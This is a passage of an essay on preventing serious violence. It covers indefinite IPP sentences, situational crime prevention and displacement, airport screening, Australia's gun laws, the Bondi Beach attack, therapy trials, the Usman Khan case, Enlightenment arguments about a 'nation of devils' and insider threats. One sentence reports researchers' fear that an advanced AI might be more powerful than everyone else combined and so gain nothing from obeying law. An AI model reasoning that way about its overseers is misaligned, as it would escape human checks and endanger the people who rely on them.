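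The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *CCRC refers cases of two men, given IPP sentences* (2026) describes two men given indefinite sentences of imprisonment for public protection (IPP). Christopher Brown set fire to two wheelie bins when he was 18, and in 2005 received an IPP sentence with a minimum of 18 months. Jamie Jackson was 19 when he wounded someone, and his minimum was two years. Both were still in prison in 2026. The Commission has sent their cases to the Court of Appeal because the original judges may not have given enough weight to their youth when assessing how dangerous they were. It is working on more than 180 similar cases. Such a mistake is serious when a sentence has no end date, because a forecast made about a teenager is a poor guide to how dangerous he will be at 38.

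On 30 June 2026, 856 IPP prisoners had still never been released, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). Another 1,415 were back in prison after a recall, which can follow a breach of release conditions without any new conviction. About eight in ten of the never-released prisoners whose tariff had expired were at least ten years past it.

By the end of September the number who had never been released had fallen to 832. It fell by 12 per cent in the year to June, and at that rate about 450 people would still be waiting for their first release in 2031. In August 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation to end the sentence and said that those still in prison would be free by 2029. The Howard League, which campaigns for penal reform, welcomed this as the beginning of the end of "a terrible injustice". Some of the remaining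 prisoners probably are dangerous, since the Parole Board has had many years to release the easier cases. Freeing all of them will probably lead to some serious crimes.

Pereboom and Caruso could fairly reply that the English IPP sentence did not meet their conditions. Supervision might have been enough for a teenager who burned two bins, and an ordinary prison is not designed for the welfare of people whom the state holds only as a precaution. But Caruso opposes detaining people without convictions partly because governments would misuse the power, and the IPP sentence shows that they can misuse it against people with convictions too. Quarantine usually ends when the patient recovers or tests negative, whereas an IPP prisoner has to wait until officials are willing to risk being blamed for what he might do.

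### What states choose not to do

A state could prevent more violence than most now do if it stopped respecting these limits. El Salvador detained tens of thousands of people on thin evidence, and killings fell sharply at the same time. Many richer countries could afford to do the same. They could also hold every violent offender until old age. That would probably have prevented the serious crimes in Alex's German group, but it would also have kept the majority, who were not convicted of any, in prison for decades. A country that refuses to do this accepts some deaths it could have prevented, because preventing them would mean imprisoning many people who would never have hurt anyone.

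Legislatures can reduce this problem by making it a crime to prepare an attack, as the British government plans to do after Southport. Caruso thinks the law often allows this already. If a would-be school shooter posts a video of his plans, a court could probably treat the video as a crime, and restraining him would then be a response to something he has done. But the earlier the preparation that the law covers, the closer this comes to detaining people on a forecast. Plenty of people buy a knife and look up a school's opening hours, so a court that convicts one of them of preparing a murder has to rely mainly on its view of what he was going to do.

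## Taking away means and opportunities

A government that can't tell who is dangerous can still make harmful acts harder for everybody. A locked door stops a burglar even if nobody knows he is one, and a metal detector finds a gun whether or not its owner meant to use it. Such measures don't require predicting what a particular person will do or imprisoning anyone for a crime he hasn't committed. The usual objection is that a determined person will go elsewhere.

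### Offender, target and guardian

In 1979 the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed what became known as routine activity theory. According to the theory, a direct attack on a person or their property requires three conditions at the same time and place: someone inclined to commit it, a suitable target, and the absence of a capable guardian. The guardian may be a police officer, but is more often a neighbour or shop assistant whose presence deters the offender.

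Crime can therefore rise even if the number of potential offenders stays the same. Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why American crime had risen in the 1960s while incomes and education were improving. More women had taken jobs and more people lived alone, so more homes stood empty during the day, and televisions had become light enough to carry away. If the share of owners who are out rises from a fifth to two-fifths, a burglar who passes 20 houses finds eight empty instead of four, so he has twice the opportunities even though he is no more inclined to steal.

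The British criminologist Ronald Clarke developed situational prevention, which aims to prevent crime by changing places, objects and routines. He and his colleagues eventually grouped its techniques into five broad strategies.

| Lever | Against ordinary crime | Against a planned attack |
|---|---|---|
| More effort | steering locks on cars | barriers that keep vehicles away from a crowd |
| More risk | better street lighting | guards and bag searches |
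| Less reward | little cash in the till | less publicity for the attacker |
| Less provocation | keeping rival football fans apart | little effect on a settled aim |
| Fewer excuses | clear signs and rules | little effect on a settled aim |

Provocation and excuses matter for people who lose their tempers or persuade themselves that a rule doesn't apply to them. Someone who has already decided to kill needs neither, so governments have to rely mainly on making an attack harder, riskier and less rewarding. Barriers and guards may also discourage him from trying because he expects to fail, which is called deterrence by denial.

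### Whether blocked offenders go elsewhere

Criminologists call it displacement when a blocked offender moves to another target, place, time or method. In 2009, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers tested how common it is. Of the more than 200 evaluations of situational projects they started with, 102 allowed some check on displacement, and these contained 574 separate checks. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each check was "consistent with" displacement or with its opposite, a spread of the benefits to places or crimes the project had not targeted.

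"Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits" (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of measures that reduce opportunities for crime. It found signs that crime had shifted, for example to a nearby area, in 26 per cent of the checks, and signs that the benefits had spread beyond the measures' targets in 27 per cent. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented. Where crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction.

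Chance may account for a good part of both percentages, because crime in any street rises in some years and falls in others for reasons unrelated to a project next door. But if most blocked offenders had moved to nearby streets, increases would have clearly outnumbered decreases. The two were about equally common, which is good evidence that displacement is not inevitable.

Studies of situational projects are weaker evidence about people with a settled intent to harm, because the projects mostly deal with ordinary offences such as theft, and researchers usually look for displacement in nearby places soon afterwards. If a man finds his former wife's building locked and waits outside her office a month later, such a study will probably miss it. Efforts to stop hijackers and terrorists are a harder test of whether taking away opportunities works.

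### Metal detectors at airports

Hijackers seized at least 130 commercial flights in the United States in the five years up to 1972, according to *The Year of the Skyjacker* (Koerner). Passengers could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass. The authorities first tried to predict which passengers would hijack a plane. *The Skies Belong to Us* (Koerner, 2013) describes how a psychologist named Dailey drew up a list of suspicious behaviour for the Federal Aviation Administration. The list included paying for a ticket in an unusual way, avoiding eye contact and seeming unconcerned about one's luggage. Dailey adjusted it to pick out at most three passengers in a thousand, whom staff would check with handheld metal detectors. The administration began testing the list at nine airports in 1969.

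The hijackings continued. On 5 January 1973 the United States began to screen every passenger, so it no longer had to guess who looked like a hijacker. William Landes found in 1978 that there were far fewer hijackings in the three years after screening began. According to CrimeSolutions, an American government guide to such research, a later meta-analysis by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley pooled five studies of tighter airport security and estimated about six fewer hijackings per unit of time. Four of the five used data from 1968 to 1988, so they probably measured many of the same events. A February 1973 agreement between the United States and Cuba to return or prosecute hijackers also helped, because Cuba had been a favourite destination.

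In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied what terrorist hijackers did after airports introduced metal detectors. They counted each type of attack by transnational terrorists in every quarter from 1968 to 1988. They used a model to predict the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of all types, and tested whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. This let them see whether one type rose as another fell (substitutes) or two moved together (complements). Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an account of Enders's research, reports that the substitution was one for one, so the number of terrorist incidents did not change.

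This differs sharply from what Guerette and Bowers found, probably because the offenders were different. A thief who finds a car locked can do without it. A terrorist group has a cause, members and money, and if it can't use them on an aeroplane, it will look for another way to use them. A lone attacker has the same commitment but fewer skills and helpers, so he is probably less able than a group to switch to another kind of attack, but more willing than a thief to try.

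### When displacement still leaves less harm

Even one-for-one substitution can save lives, because the second method may be less deadly than the first. Suppose that 100 attackers would each kill ten people, and a new barrier blocks all of them. Half give up and the other half switch to a method that kills five. Fifty attackers then kill 250 people instead of 1,000, and the barrier has prevented three-quarters of the deaths despite a great deal of displacement. In general,

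*share of the harm that remains = 1 − b × (1 − s × d)*

where *b* is the share of attackers whom the barrier blocks, *s* is the share of those who switch, and *d* is how deadly the new method is compared with the old. If the barrier blocks only 60 of the 100, the other 40 still kill 400 people, the 30 who switch kill 150, and 55 per cent of the harm remains. The table gives the number of deaths if the barrier blocks everybody.

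| Share who switch | New method half as deadly | Equally deadly | Three times as deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 125 | 250 | 750 |
| 50% | 250 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 100% | 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Deaths go up only if *s × d* is greater than one. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as he can will usually have chosen the deadliest method open to him, so his second choice should be less deadly. Switching also takes time, and he may give himself away while he looks for new equipment or asks for advice.

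The argument is less reassuring when attackers did not mainly want to kill. Many hijackers of that period wanted a ransom, a political concession or a flight to another country, and they often released their hostages alive. If screening pushed some groups from hijacking to assassination, deaths could have risen even if the number of incidents stayed the same. But a kidnapping usually involves far fewer hostages than a hijacking. We can't tell from counts of incidents whether metal detectors reduced the total harm that terrorists did, though the detectors plainly made flying safer.

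### Australia's gun laws after Port Arthur

Restrictions on weapons apply the same idea to a whole country. In April 1996 a gunman with semi-automatic rifles killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks the federal and state governments had adopted a National Firearms Agreement, which banned most private ownership of semi-automatic rifles and shotguns. Owners had to register every gun and show a genuine reason for having it, and self-defence did not count as one. The government also bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns.

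The public health researcher Simon Chapman and his colleagues counted 13 shootings with at least five deaths in the 18 years before the law and none in the ten and a half years after it. At the old rate, Australia would have had about seven or eight in the second period. If the shootings were independent, the chance of having none would be about one in 2,000. But one massacre can inspire another, so they may not have been independent, which would make long gaps less surprising.

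Critics of the law pointed to New Zealand. Samara McPhedran and Jeanine Baker argued in 2011 that it had gone just as long without a mass shooting, although it still allowed many of the guns that Australia had banned. But New Zealand has only about a fifth as many people, so a gap that long could easily be luck. The gap ended in 2019, when a man killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch with semi-automatic weapons he had bought legally. Australia had also had a mass shooting by then, in 2018, when a man in Western Australia shot dead six members of his family.

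The law probably made massacres rarer or smaller, but there were too few of them for anyone to say by how much. It did not permanently reduce the number of guns, which was higher than ever by the law's thirtieth anniversary, according to SBS News' *Thirty years after Port Arthur, gun numbers in Australia are higher* (2026). The government counted a record 4.1 million in 2025, though Australia's population has grown by about half since 1996, so the record is less dramatic than it sounds. Most of the weapons that can kill dozens of people in a few minutes remained banned. If the law had a lasting effect on massacres, it probably came from restricting the kinds of guns people could own.

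### The Bondi Beach attack

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen fired on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney, killing 15 people and injuring about 40. According to the prosecution's account in Mondaq's *Bondi Beach shooting Royal Commission*, a father and son, inspired by Islamic State, took three guns to a publicly advertised event attended by about 1,000 people. They also threw homemade bombs, which failed to explode. Police shot the father dead. The son faces 15 murder charges and had not entered a plea as of August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack*.

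The father held a valid firearms licence. The Queenslander's *‘Something has failed’* (2026) reports that he had been able to buy six guns although counter-terrorism authorities knew of his son. Australia's domestic intelligence service had taken an interest in the son in 2019. SSAA, a shooters' association, notes that the licence meant the police had judged the father "fit and proper" to have one. A ban on a type of weapon avoids such judgements, but to grant a licence an official has to predict whether a particular applicant will be safe. In this case the official also needed to know about the applicant's son.

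The Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach had few guardians. Israel National News' *Commission report reveals* describes an email in which a Jewish security group told police before the event that a terrorist attack on the community was likely. The police replied that they could not spare officers to stay on site and offered passing patrols. City Hub's *Interim Bondi Royal Commission Report Finds Police Monitoring Hanukah Event* adds that officers monitoring the event had instructions not to stay. JNS's *Australian police to establish armed unit after deadly Bondi Beach terror attack* reports that those who fought the gunmen had only pistols against two shotguns and a hunting rifle. A few officers at the entrance would probably have shortened the attack, though they might not have stopped it.

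The government appointed the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, led by the former High Court judge Virginia Bell. A royal commission is Australia's most powerful form of inquiry. Its *Interim Report* (2026) made 14 recommendations, five of them confidential. The public ones include more police protection for Jewish events, an updated firearms agreement and a national gun buyback. The public version leaves out how the gunmen planned and carried out the attack, to avoid prejudicing the criminal case, according to the legal-aid guide *Explainer Interim Report* (2026). The final report is now due on 18 December 2026, according to SBS News' *Antisemitism royal commission to report later than planned* (2026).

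Bell also reported that no agency had identified a legal gap that impeded it in preventing or responding to such an attack. Bell still recommended tighter gun laws, because the use of licensed guns "highlights the risks inherent in the availability of firearms". The finding is about the powers of the police and intelligence agencies, and the recommendations are about which guns other people may own, so they don't contradict each other, although Sporting Shooter's *Royal Commission says pre-Bondi laws were no problem but wants to burden* says they do.

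If the magazine doubts that the new limits would have prevented this attack, it has a stronger case. According to the Morning Star (2026), the reforms include a maximum of four guns per person, and the gunmen brought three. Better information could have made more difference. In its response to the interim report, the Australian Government (2026) says that a law passed in January 2026 lets state licensing authorities use federal intelligence and background checks. An official who sees that the intelligence service once had concerns about an applicant's son can at least ask more questions. But many people with such a relative will never hurt anyone, so a rule that refused them all would produce many false positives.

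### What everyone else pays

Situational prevention burdens people who meant no harm. Within days of the attack at Bondi, the state of New South Wales capped the number of guns a person may own, and by November 2026 its parliament was holding an inquiry into a bill to repeal the new laws. The Queenslander quotes Robert Gregory of the Australian Jewish Association, who supports repeal and asked why a farmer or sporting shooter should "be penalised because two Islamic terrorists committed an atrocity". Leon Elski, who had shielded his eight-year-old daughter with his body at Bondi, wanted stronger checks on why people seek a gun licence and was willing to discuss the details.

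A reasonable answer to Gregory's question is that giving up a fifth rifle is a far smaller loss than the years in prison that preventive detention imposes on harmless people. But small losses add up when millions of people bear them. The gunmen used three guns in a country with 4.1 million. Similarly, if a billion air passengers a year each spent ten minutes in a security queue, together they would lose about 19,000 years. If we counted an hour in a queue as an hour of life lost, screening would have to save some 475 people with 40 years left to live, every year, to be worth it. That overstates the loss, since most people would much rather wait an hour than lose an hour of life, but even at a tenth of that value screening would have to save about 48 such people a year.

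Guarding one place can also shift the risk to people who had no say in the decision. If a synagogue or a bank hires guards, an attacker may choose a less protected place instead. A government can limit this by protecting the most attractive targets first, but it can't guard every school, market and bus queue.

The method works best when the harmful object is scarce, easy to recognise and of little use to most people. Few Australians needed a semi-automatic rifle for their work, so most of them lost nothing from the ban. The Southport attacker used a knife, which almost every household owns. A government can make it harder for teenagers to buy knives, but to take them from everyone who might misuse one, it would have to remove them from nearly every kitchen.

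As a means of harm becomes cheaper and easier to use, more of the people who want to do harm can get it. Suppose one person in 100,000 wants to kill as many strangers as possible. That is 500 people in a country of 50 million. If only one person in 1,000 has the money and skill to obtain a very deadly weapon, and malice is unrelated to either, we should expect one would-be killer who can obtain it for every two countries of that size. If one person in ten can obtain it, there will be about 50 in each country, although nobody's intentions have changed. This is why states guard the materials for weapons of mass destruction so closely.

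Restrictions are hardest to apply when the harmful means is information. A government can reduce the number of rifles in a country by buying them and melting them down. But if thousands of people have copied a set of instructions, destroying one copy achieves almost nothing. The government then has to look for materials or equipment that the instructions require and that are still hard to get.

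## Changing the intention to harm

Punishment, prison and locked doors don't remove the wish to harm. Someone who no longer wants to kill doesn't need to be guarded and won't look for another weapon or victim. Prisons, hospitals and charities have therefore tried to change what violent people want, or at least what they do when they are angry.

### How treatment should work

The most common method is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which therapists have long used to treat depression and anxiety. Suppose someone shoves a young man in a market, and he immediately thinks that the shove is an insult and that everyone will call him weak if he lets it pass. A counsellor first teaches him to notice that thought before he acts on it. The young man then learns to question it, since the shove may have been an accident, and to consider what will happen if he hits back. Next he practises a different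 response, first in role-play and then in harder and harder real situations, and tells the group how it went. The practice matters because new habits can also change how a person thinks.

Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023) explain in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* that cognitive behavioral therapy could reduce violence to the extent that violence comes from automatic decisions and distorted thinking. For example, someone may lash out in haste or exaggerate how hostile his rivals are.

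Some programmes also provide a job or money. In the choice model of deterrence, a legal income makes staying out of trouble worth more. It can also give a man some standing among people who don't admire him for fighting.

Programmes for extremists often rely on mentors. *Inquests Arising from the Deaths in the Fishmongers’ Hall Terror Attack* (2021), a coroner's report, describes one such programme, the British Home Office's Desistance and Disengagement Programme. A released terrorist may get a theological mentor and a practical one, who helps him look for work. The hope is that he will give up the beliefs that justified violence and rely less on the friends who shared them.

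### Therapy and cash in Liberia

The best evidence that therapy can work comes from Monrovia, the capital of Liberia, where years of civil war ended in 2003. Researchers recruited 999 men, aged 25 on average, who were active in crime and violence. The researchers assigned therapy by a public draw and $200 in cash by a second draw. For the therapy, groups of 20 men met with two facilitators three times a week for eight weeks. Most facilitators were former fighters or criminals. Therapy and cash together cost $530 per man, about eight months of his usual earnings.

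Blattman and colleagues measured the results with an index of seven kinds of antisocial behaviour and attitudes, including theft, fighting, drug selling and carrying a weapon. The table shows how each group differed from the men who got neither therapy nor cash. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the men's scores varied.

| | After one month | After one year | After ten years |
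|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy and cash | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A fall of 0.25 means that the average treated man would rank about 40th among 100 untreated men, ordered from least to most antisocial. After ten years, the untreated men reported an average of 1.8 thefts and robberies a fortnight, and the men who had received both therapy and cash reported about half as many, or about 23 fewer a year per man. By comparison, a year in an Italian prison prevented 14 to 18 reported crimes, although the Liberian count includes petty thefts that nobody would have reported.

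Almost none of this came from making the men richer. Most of them put the cash into small businesses such as street trading, and most of those businesses failed within a year. Blattman and colleagues suspect that the money let the men eat and dress decently for a few months without stealing, which gave them time to practise what they had learned. The trial could not test that explanation directly.

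Among the quarter of men who had been the most violent and criminal at the start, therapy with cash lowered the index by 1.25 standard deviations after ten years, while the effect on the other men was close to zero. This is encouraging because the Italian pardon suggested that the threat of prison has little effect on the most serious offenders.

There are several reasons for caution. The ten-year result for therapy alone is borderline significant, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about six times in a hundred. All the figures are also self-reported, and the men who had been through therapy knew which answers would please. After the one-year survey, researchers spent several days getting to know 240 of the respondents and compared what they learned with the survey answers on four topics, including theft. The two agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and treated men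 did not clearly hide more than the others. Nobody repeated this check after ten years. Deaths, which are harder to misreport, did not fall. By the ten-year mark, 103 of the men had died, about a quarter of them violently, mostly killed by mobs who took them for thieves.

The therapists had also tried to get the men to see themselves as ordinary members of society and reject crime. Ten years later, the men who had received therapy and cash were more patient, and there was weaker evidence that they had better self-control. But Blattman and colleagues found no evidence that the men's identity or values had changed. Even this successful treatment may have taught men to manage their anger and think ahead without changing what they thought was right.

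### Jobs and therapy in Chicago

An earlier trial in Chicago, Becoming a Man, offered group sessions to pupils at risk of crime and followed nearly 5,000 of them. Arrests fell by about half during the programme, but the effect faded soon after. The trial did not settle whether therapy could prevent killings, and the University of Chicago Crime Lab (2023) wrote that there was no evidence on whether cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) combined with a job reduces shootings and homicides.

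*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with 2,456 men. The programme, READI Chicago, offered an 18-month job along with CBT and other support. An algorithm picked some of the men, and people who knew the neighbourhoods referred others. Both methods found men in great danger. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men.

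The most encouraging declines were among men whom outreach workers had referred and whose predicted risk was also high. This fits the Liberian finding that the most dangerous men benefit the most. But an effect in one subgroup is weaker evidence than an effect across everyone invited, so a city that copied READI could not count on a large fall in shootings.

### Treatment in prison

Prisons have run treatment programmes for much longer, with less evidence of success. *Effectiveness of psychological interventions in prison to reduce recidivism* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 randomised trials with 9,443 participants in total. Across all the trials, the odds ratio for reoffending was 0.72, which means that if 40 per cent of untreated prisoners reoffend, about 32 per cent of treated ones would. But small trials tend to exaggerate benefits, partly because researchers are less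 likely to publish a small trial that found nothing. When Beaudry and colleagues left out trials that had treated fewer than 50 people, the odds ratio rose to 0.87, or about 37 per cent reoffending instead of 40. The margin of error then ran from 31 to 43 per cent, so the treatments may have helped somewhat, done nothing or made matters slightly worse.

England's main prison course for sexual offenders is the best-known example of a treatment with disappointing results. Men spent about 180 hours in groups of eight, describing their offence, challenging the beliefs that had excused it and doing exercises to build empathy with victims. *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017) compared 2,562 men who started the course with 13,219 who did not, matching them on 87 factors such as criminal record. Over an average of 8.2 years,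 10.0 per cent of the treated men committed another sexual offence, compared with 8.0 per cent of the matched men. Offences involving indecent images of children accounted for much of the gap.

The matching had a weakness that could make the course look worse than it was. When places were short, staff gave weight to signs of sadism or sexual interest in children, and the researchers had no good data on either. The treated men may therefore have been more dangerous to begin with. Mews and colleagues calculated that, for the data to be compatible with a real reduction of two percentage points, such a hidden factor would have to raise both the odds of taking the course and the odds of reoffending by 122 per cent. That is possible but seems unlikely, and the course most likely had little effect in either direction.

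*Social‐Therapeutic Custodial Treatment of Individuals Who Committed Sexual Offences*, a matched evaluation from April 2026, supports this. It found a gap of the same size in the other direction, with 6.0 per cent of treated men and 8.0 per cent of untreated men committing another sexual offence, but it could not rule out chance as the cause.

The authorities have since cancelled the English course. COMPEN's *SOTP* quotes a prisoner who had spent seven years waiting for and taking this course and its sequel: "now they tell me it's made me worse?"

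### Psychopathic patients at Oak Ridge

A treatment can also help one group and harm another. Oak Ridge, a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, ran a therapeutic community, in which patients live together and do much of the work of treating one another. Staff thought it especially suitable for psychopaths, people who typically feel little remorse or empathy and readily manipulate others. *Evaluation of a Maximum Security Therapeutic Community for Psychopaths* (Rice, Harris and Cormier, 1992) compared 176 patients who had spent at least two years there with similar offenders who had not, most of whom had gone to prison. After release, the treated patients committed less violence than their untreated counterparts if they were not psychopaths, but more if they were.

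This study was not a randomised trial either, and matching on age, criminal history and offence may have missed other differences between the groups. But if staff had simply picked more dangerous patients for the programme, the other patients should have looked worse too, and they looked better. One possible explanation is that the programme taught everyone to read other people's feelings and talk fluently about their own. Most patients could use those skills to get on with people, while a psychopath could use them to deceive and exploit.

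Therapeutic communities are not harmful in general. They did better than other treatments in Beaudry and colleagues' review, though only two trials tested them. *Drug use among people in prison* cites compelling evidence that they reduce reoffending among prisoners who use drugs. The Oak Ridge result shows the risk of giving the same treatment to people with different motives.

### People with a settled aim of killing

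None of these samples consists of people with a settled intention to kill, though several probably include a few. The men in Monrovia were mostly thieves, drug sellers and brawlers. READI's participants came closest, since some may have been planning revenge, but many American shootings start as arguments. A patient at Oak Ridge could be extremely dangerous without a particular victim or plan in mind.

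Researchers would find it hard to recruit such people, because a man who thinks his victims deserve to die doesn't want a therapist to change his mind. All 29 prison trials relied on volunteers, and the English course required consent.

If he did attend, CBT might not change his aim. It helps people who act in haste and regret it, and he is not acting in haste. The Liberian men became more patient, but patience would also help someone planning a massacre. A therapist would have to change his values, which is the part of the Liberian programme with the least evidence of success.

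Mentors try to change extremists' values, but it is difficult to find out whether they succeed. Suppose 4 per cent of released terrorists would attack again, and mentoring halves that figure. In a trial with 200 men in each group, we would expect eight attackers without mentoring and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Few countries release enough terrorists to run even a trial of that size.

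### Usman Khan

British police arrested Usman Khan in 2010, when he was 19, and he later admitted preparing for terrorism by trying to set up a militant training camp in Kashmir. In prison he bullied and radicalised other inmates. In April 2018 a prison psychologist concluded that he was still strongly committed to extremism and likely to return to it. Shortly before his release that December, there was intelligence that he meant to carry out an attack. The authorities still had to release him because his release was automatic and, as BBC News' *Fishmongers' Hall* explains, the Parole Board had no say.

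For eleven months he appeared to do well. He wore a GPS tag, kept to his conditions and saw his mentors. MI5 and the police monitored him and detected nothing suspicious. He also stayed in touch with Learning Together, a Cambridge University programme in which students and prisoners study side by side. On 29 November 2019, with his probation officer's permission, he travelled alone to the programme's anniversary event at Fishmongers' Hall in London. There he fatally stabbed Jack Merritt, who worked for the programme, and Saskia Jones, a former student who supported it. Other guests fought him off with whatever they could find, and police shot him dead on London Bridge.

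The inquest jury found that officials had a "blind spot to Khan's unique risks" because of his "poster boy" image. The Independent's *More people may die in terrorist attacks unless prisoners are managed differently* explains that he had been held up as a success of Learning Together. Just before the attack, his probation officer had nearly finished a new risk assessment, which was far less thorough than the psychologist's and suggested a much lower risk rating.

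Officials had reason to doubt Khan. He told probation staff that he had only wanted to build a mosque or a religious school, which contradicted his guilty plea. He also claimed to have stood up to extremists in prison, where he had been one of their leaders. His probation officer gave these lies little weight. The coroner criticised officials for relying on "compliance", which meant only that Khan was polite and that nobody had caught him breaking a rule. Even this compliance was partly false, because tests after his death showed that he had been taking cocaine.

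It is less certain that Khan was planning an attack all along. His practical mentoring had stopped abruptly that autumn, he could not find a job, and he was increasingly alone. Psychologists had already said that isolation might draw him back to extremism. The coroner could not tell whether losing the mentor contributed. Khan made his first known purchases for the attack only nine days before it. He may have lied about his past from the start and decided to kill much later. In either case, his good behaviour was a poor predictor of what he would do.

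The coroner did not want the case to end such programmes. He had seen offenders who had benefited greatly from Learning Together, and he asked for better checks on who took part and on the risks of each event.

### Why seeming reformed proves little

Evidence of reform is useful only if reformed people are much more likely to produce it than people who are pretending. Suppose a probation service supervises 100 men, 20 of whom still intend serious harm. Over a year, 76 of the 80 reformed men and 18 of the other 20 keep all the rules. Of the men with perfect records, 19 per cent still intend serious harm, compared with 20 per cent of the whole group, so the service has learned almost nothing about which men have reformed.

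Now suppose officers compare what each man says about his crimes with the court and prison records, and catch 15 of the 20 dangerous men in serious lies, but only eight of the 80 reformed ones. Of the 23 they catch, 65 per cent are dangerous, compared with only 6 per cent of the other 77. The numbers are invented, but this is roughly how the psychologist worked in 2018, and her assessment proved to be the better one. The method would lose much of its value if offenders learned to expect it and made their accounts match the records.

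Seeming to have changed is weaker evidence of real change when a person has more to gain from it. Khan did not need to seem reformed to leave prison, but seeming reformed helped him win looser conditions and an invitation to London. A man serving an indeterminate sentence has far more to gain because his release depends on it, so he has a strong reason to enrol on a course whether or not he means to change. Interviewers detect lies only slightly better than chance. This is also unfair to prisoners who really have changed, because a patient liar can do anything they can do to show it.

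## Whether rules can work without good will, and who restrains the enforcers

Because it is hard to tell whether a dangerous man has changed, rules that restrain him either way would help. Philosophers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries tried to work out how selfish or even wicked people could live together in peace. Their answers depend on enforcers, who come from the same population.

### A nation of devils

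Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in their power to kill, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others who are in the same danger. People fight for gain, safety and reputation, and the need for safety makes even peaceful people dangerous, because someone who expects an attack has reason to strike first. His remedy is for everyone to give up the right to use force as they see fit, provided others do the same, and to accept a common power that they all fear. Promises alone would not be enough, since "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". Hobbes reminded readers who found this view too dark that they locked their doors at night, and their chests even against their own servants.

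Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), applied similar reasoning to the people who govern. He endorsed the maxim that whoever designs a constitution should assume every man is a knave who cares only for his private interest. Although he thought the maxim false as a description of people, he defended it in politics because people behave worse in groups, where a man who does something shameful for his party can count on its approval. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest moves just over half its members, the whole body acts as if none were honest. He concluded that a constitution should divide power so that each office serves the public by pursuing its own interest.

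Kant, in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), agreed that the natural condition of people living side by side is war. He claimed that even a nation of devils could set up a state, as long as they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws that protect him but secretly wants to exempt himself from them. If they arrange their institutions well, their selfish aims hold one another in check, and they behave in public as though they had no evil intentions, which makes them good citizens even if they aren't good people.

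### What the devils would need

Intelligence alone does not make a devil obey the law. In the choice model of deterrence, he obeys a law only if he expects to do worse by breaking it. He has to think ahead, which a man in a rage does not do. He also needs something to lose, so the argument doesn't cover an attacker who plans to die. And he has to believe that he will probably be caught, which is hard to ensure when everyone is looking for ways to cheat in secret.

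The devils must also be roughly equal in power. If one were stronger than all the others combined, he would gain nothing by accepting a law that bound him. Some researchers fear that advanced AI could be in that position.

Finally, somebody has to enforce the law. Suppose the devils agree to fine thieves and appoint one of themselves to collect the fines. The collector is a devil too, so he will take a bribe from a thief if it is worth more than doing his job, and he may fine devils who have stolen nothing. They could appoint an inspector to watch him, but the inspector would also need watching. This chain either goes on forever, ends with somebody whom nobody watches, or closes into a circle in which they watch one another.

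Hobbes ended the chain of enforcers with a sovereign who makes no promises to his subjects. This protects people from their neighbours but not from the ruler. Hume and Kant preferred to divide power. Kant held that a republic separates the people who make the laws from those who carry them out, and that a state that carries out laws it has made itself is a despotism.

A circle of this kind can work even among selfish people if exposing a crime pays better than joining it. Suppose three guards protect goods worth £100,000, and any guard who exposes a plot receives £40,000. A thief would have to offer each guard more than £40,000 to keep quiet, and the total of over £120,000 is more than the goods are worth. However, a selfish paymaster would rather keep the reward, so somebody must make him pay it. If the circle is enlarged to include him, the same problem arises with whoever enforces the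 rule against him.

Hume found the same gap in the British constitution. The House of Commons controlled the money, so it could have taken every other power from the Crown, and nothing outside the House could stop it. He thought its members held back out of self-interest, since many hoped the Crown would give them jobs. But he also wrote that the Crown prevailed when "assisted by the honest and disinterested part of the house", so even in his account the system depended partly on honest members.

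### Harm from the inside

An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it to do harm. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered patients for more than twenty years, and a public inquiry identified 215 victims. His job gave him access to lethal drugs, his patients' trust and the authority to certify why they had died. The law required a second doctor to sign before a cremation, but that doctor usually relied on Shipman's own account of the death. In March 1998 Linda Reynolds, one of the doctors who countersigned his forms, reported that too many of his patients were dying. The police investigated but took no action, and he killed three more people. He also forged a victim's will, and her daughter, a solicitor, went to the police, who arrested him that September.

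A measure against outsiders can also make an insider more dangerous. After September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors strong enough to keep hijackers out. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 stepped out of the cockpit. The co-pilot, who had hidden a serious mental illness from his employer, locked him out and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The crew had a code for opening the door in an emergency, but the person inside could override it, because a hijacker might have forced someone to reveal the code. Such doors probably prevent hijackings, but they do so by making everyone on board depend on the person at the controls.

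*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) draws lessons for people who protect nuclear material from cases in banks, armies and intelligence agencies. In one database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, guards had committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts. Guards are therefore a source of the thefts they are hired to prevent, though they may be no more likely to steal than clerks, since such sites employ many guards.

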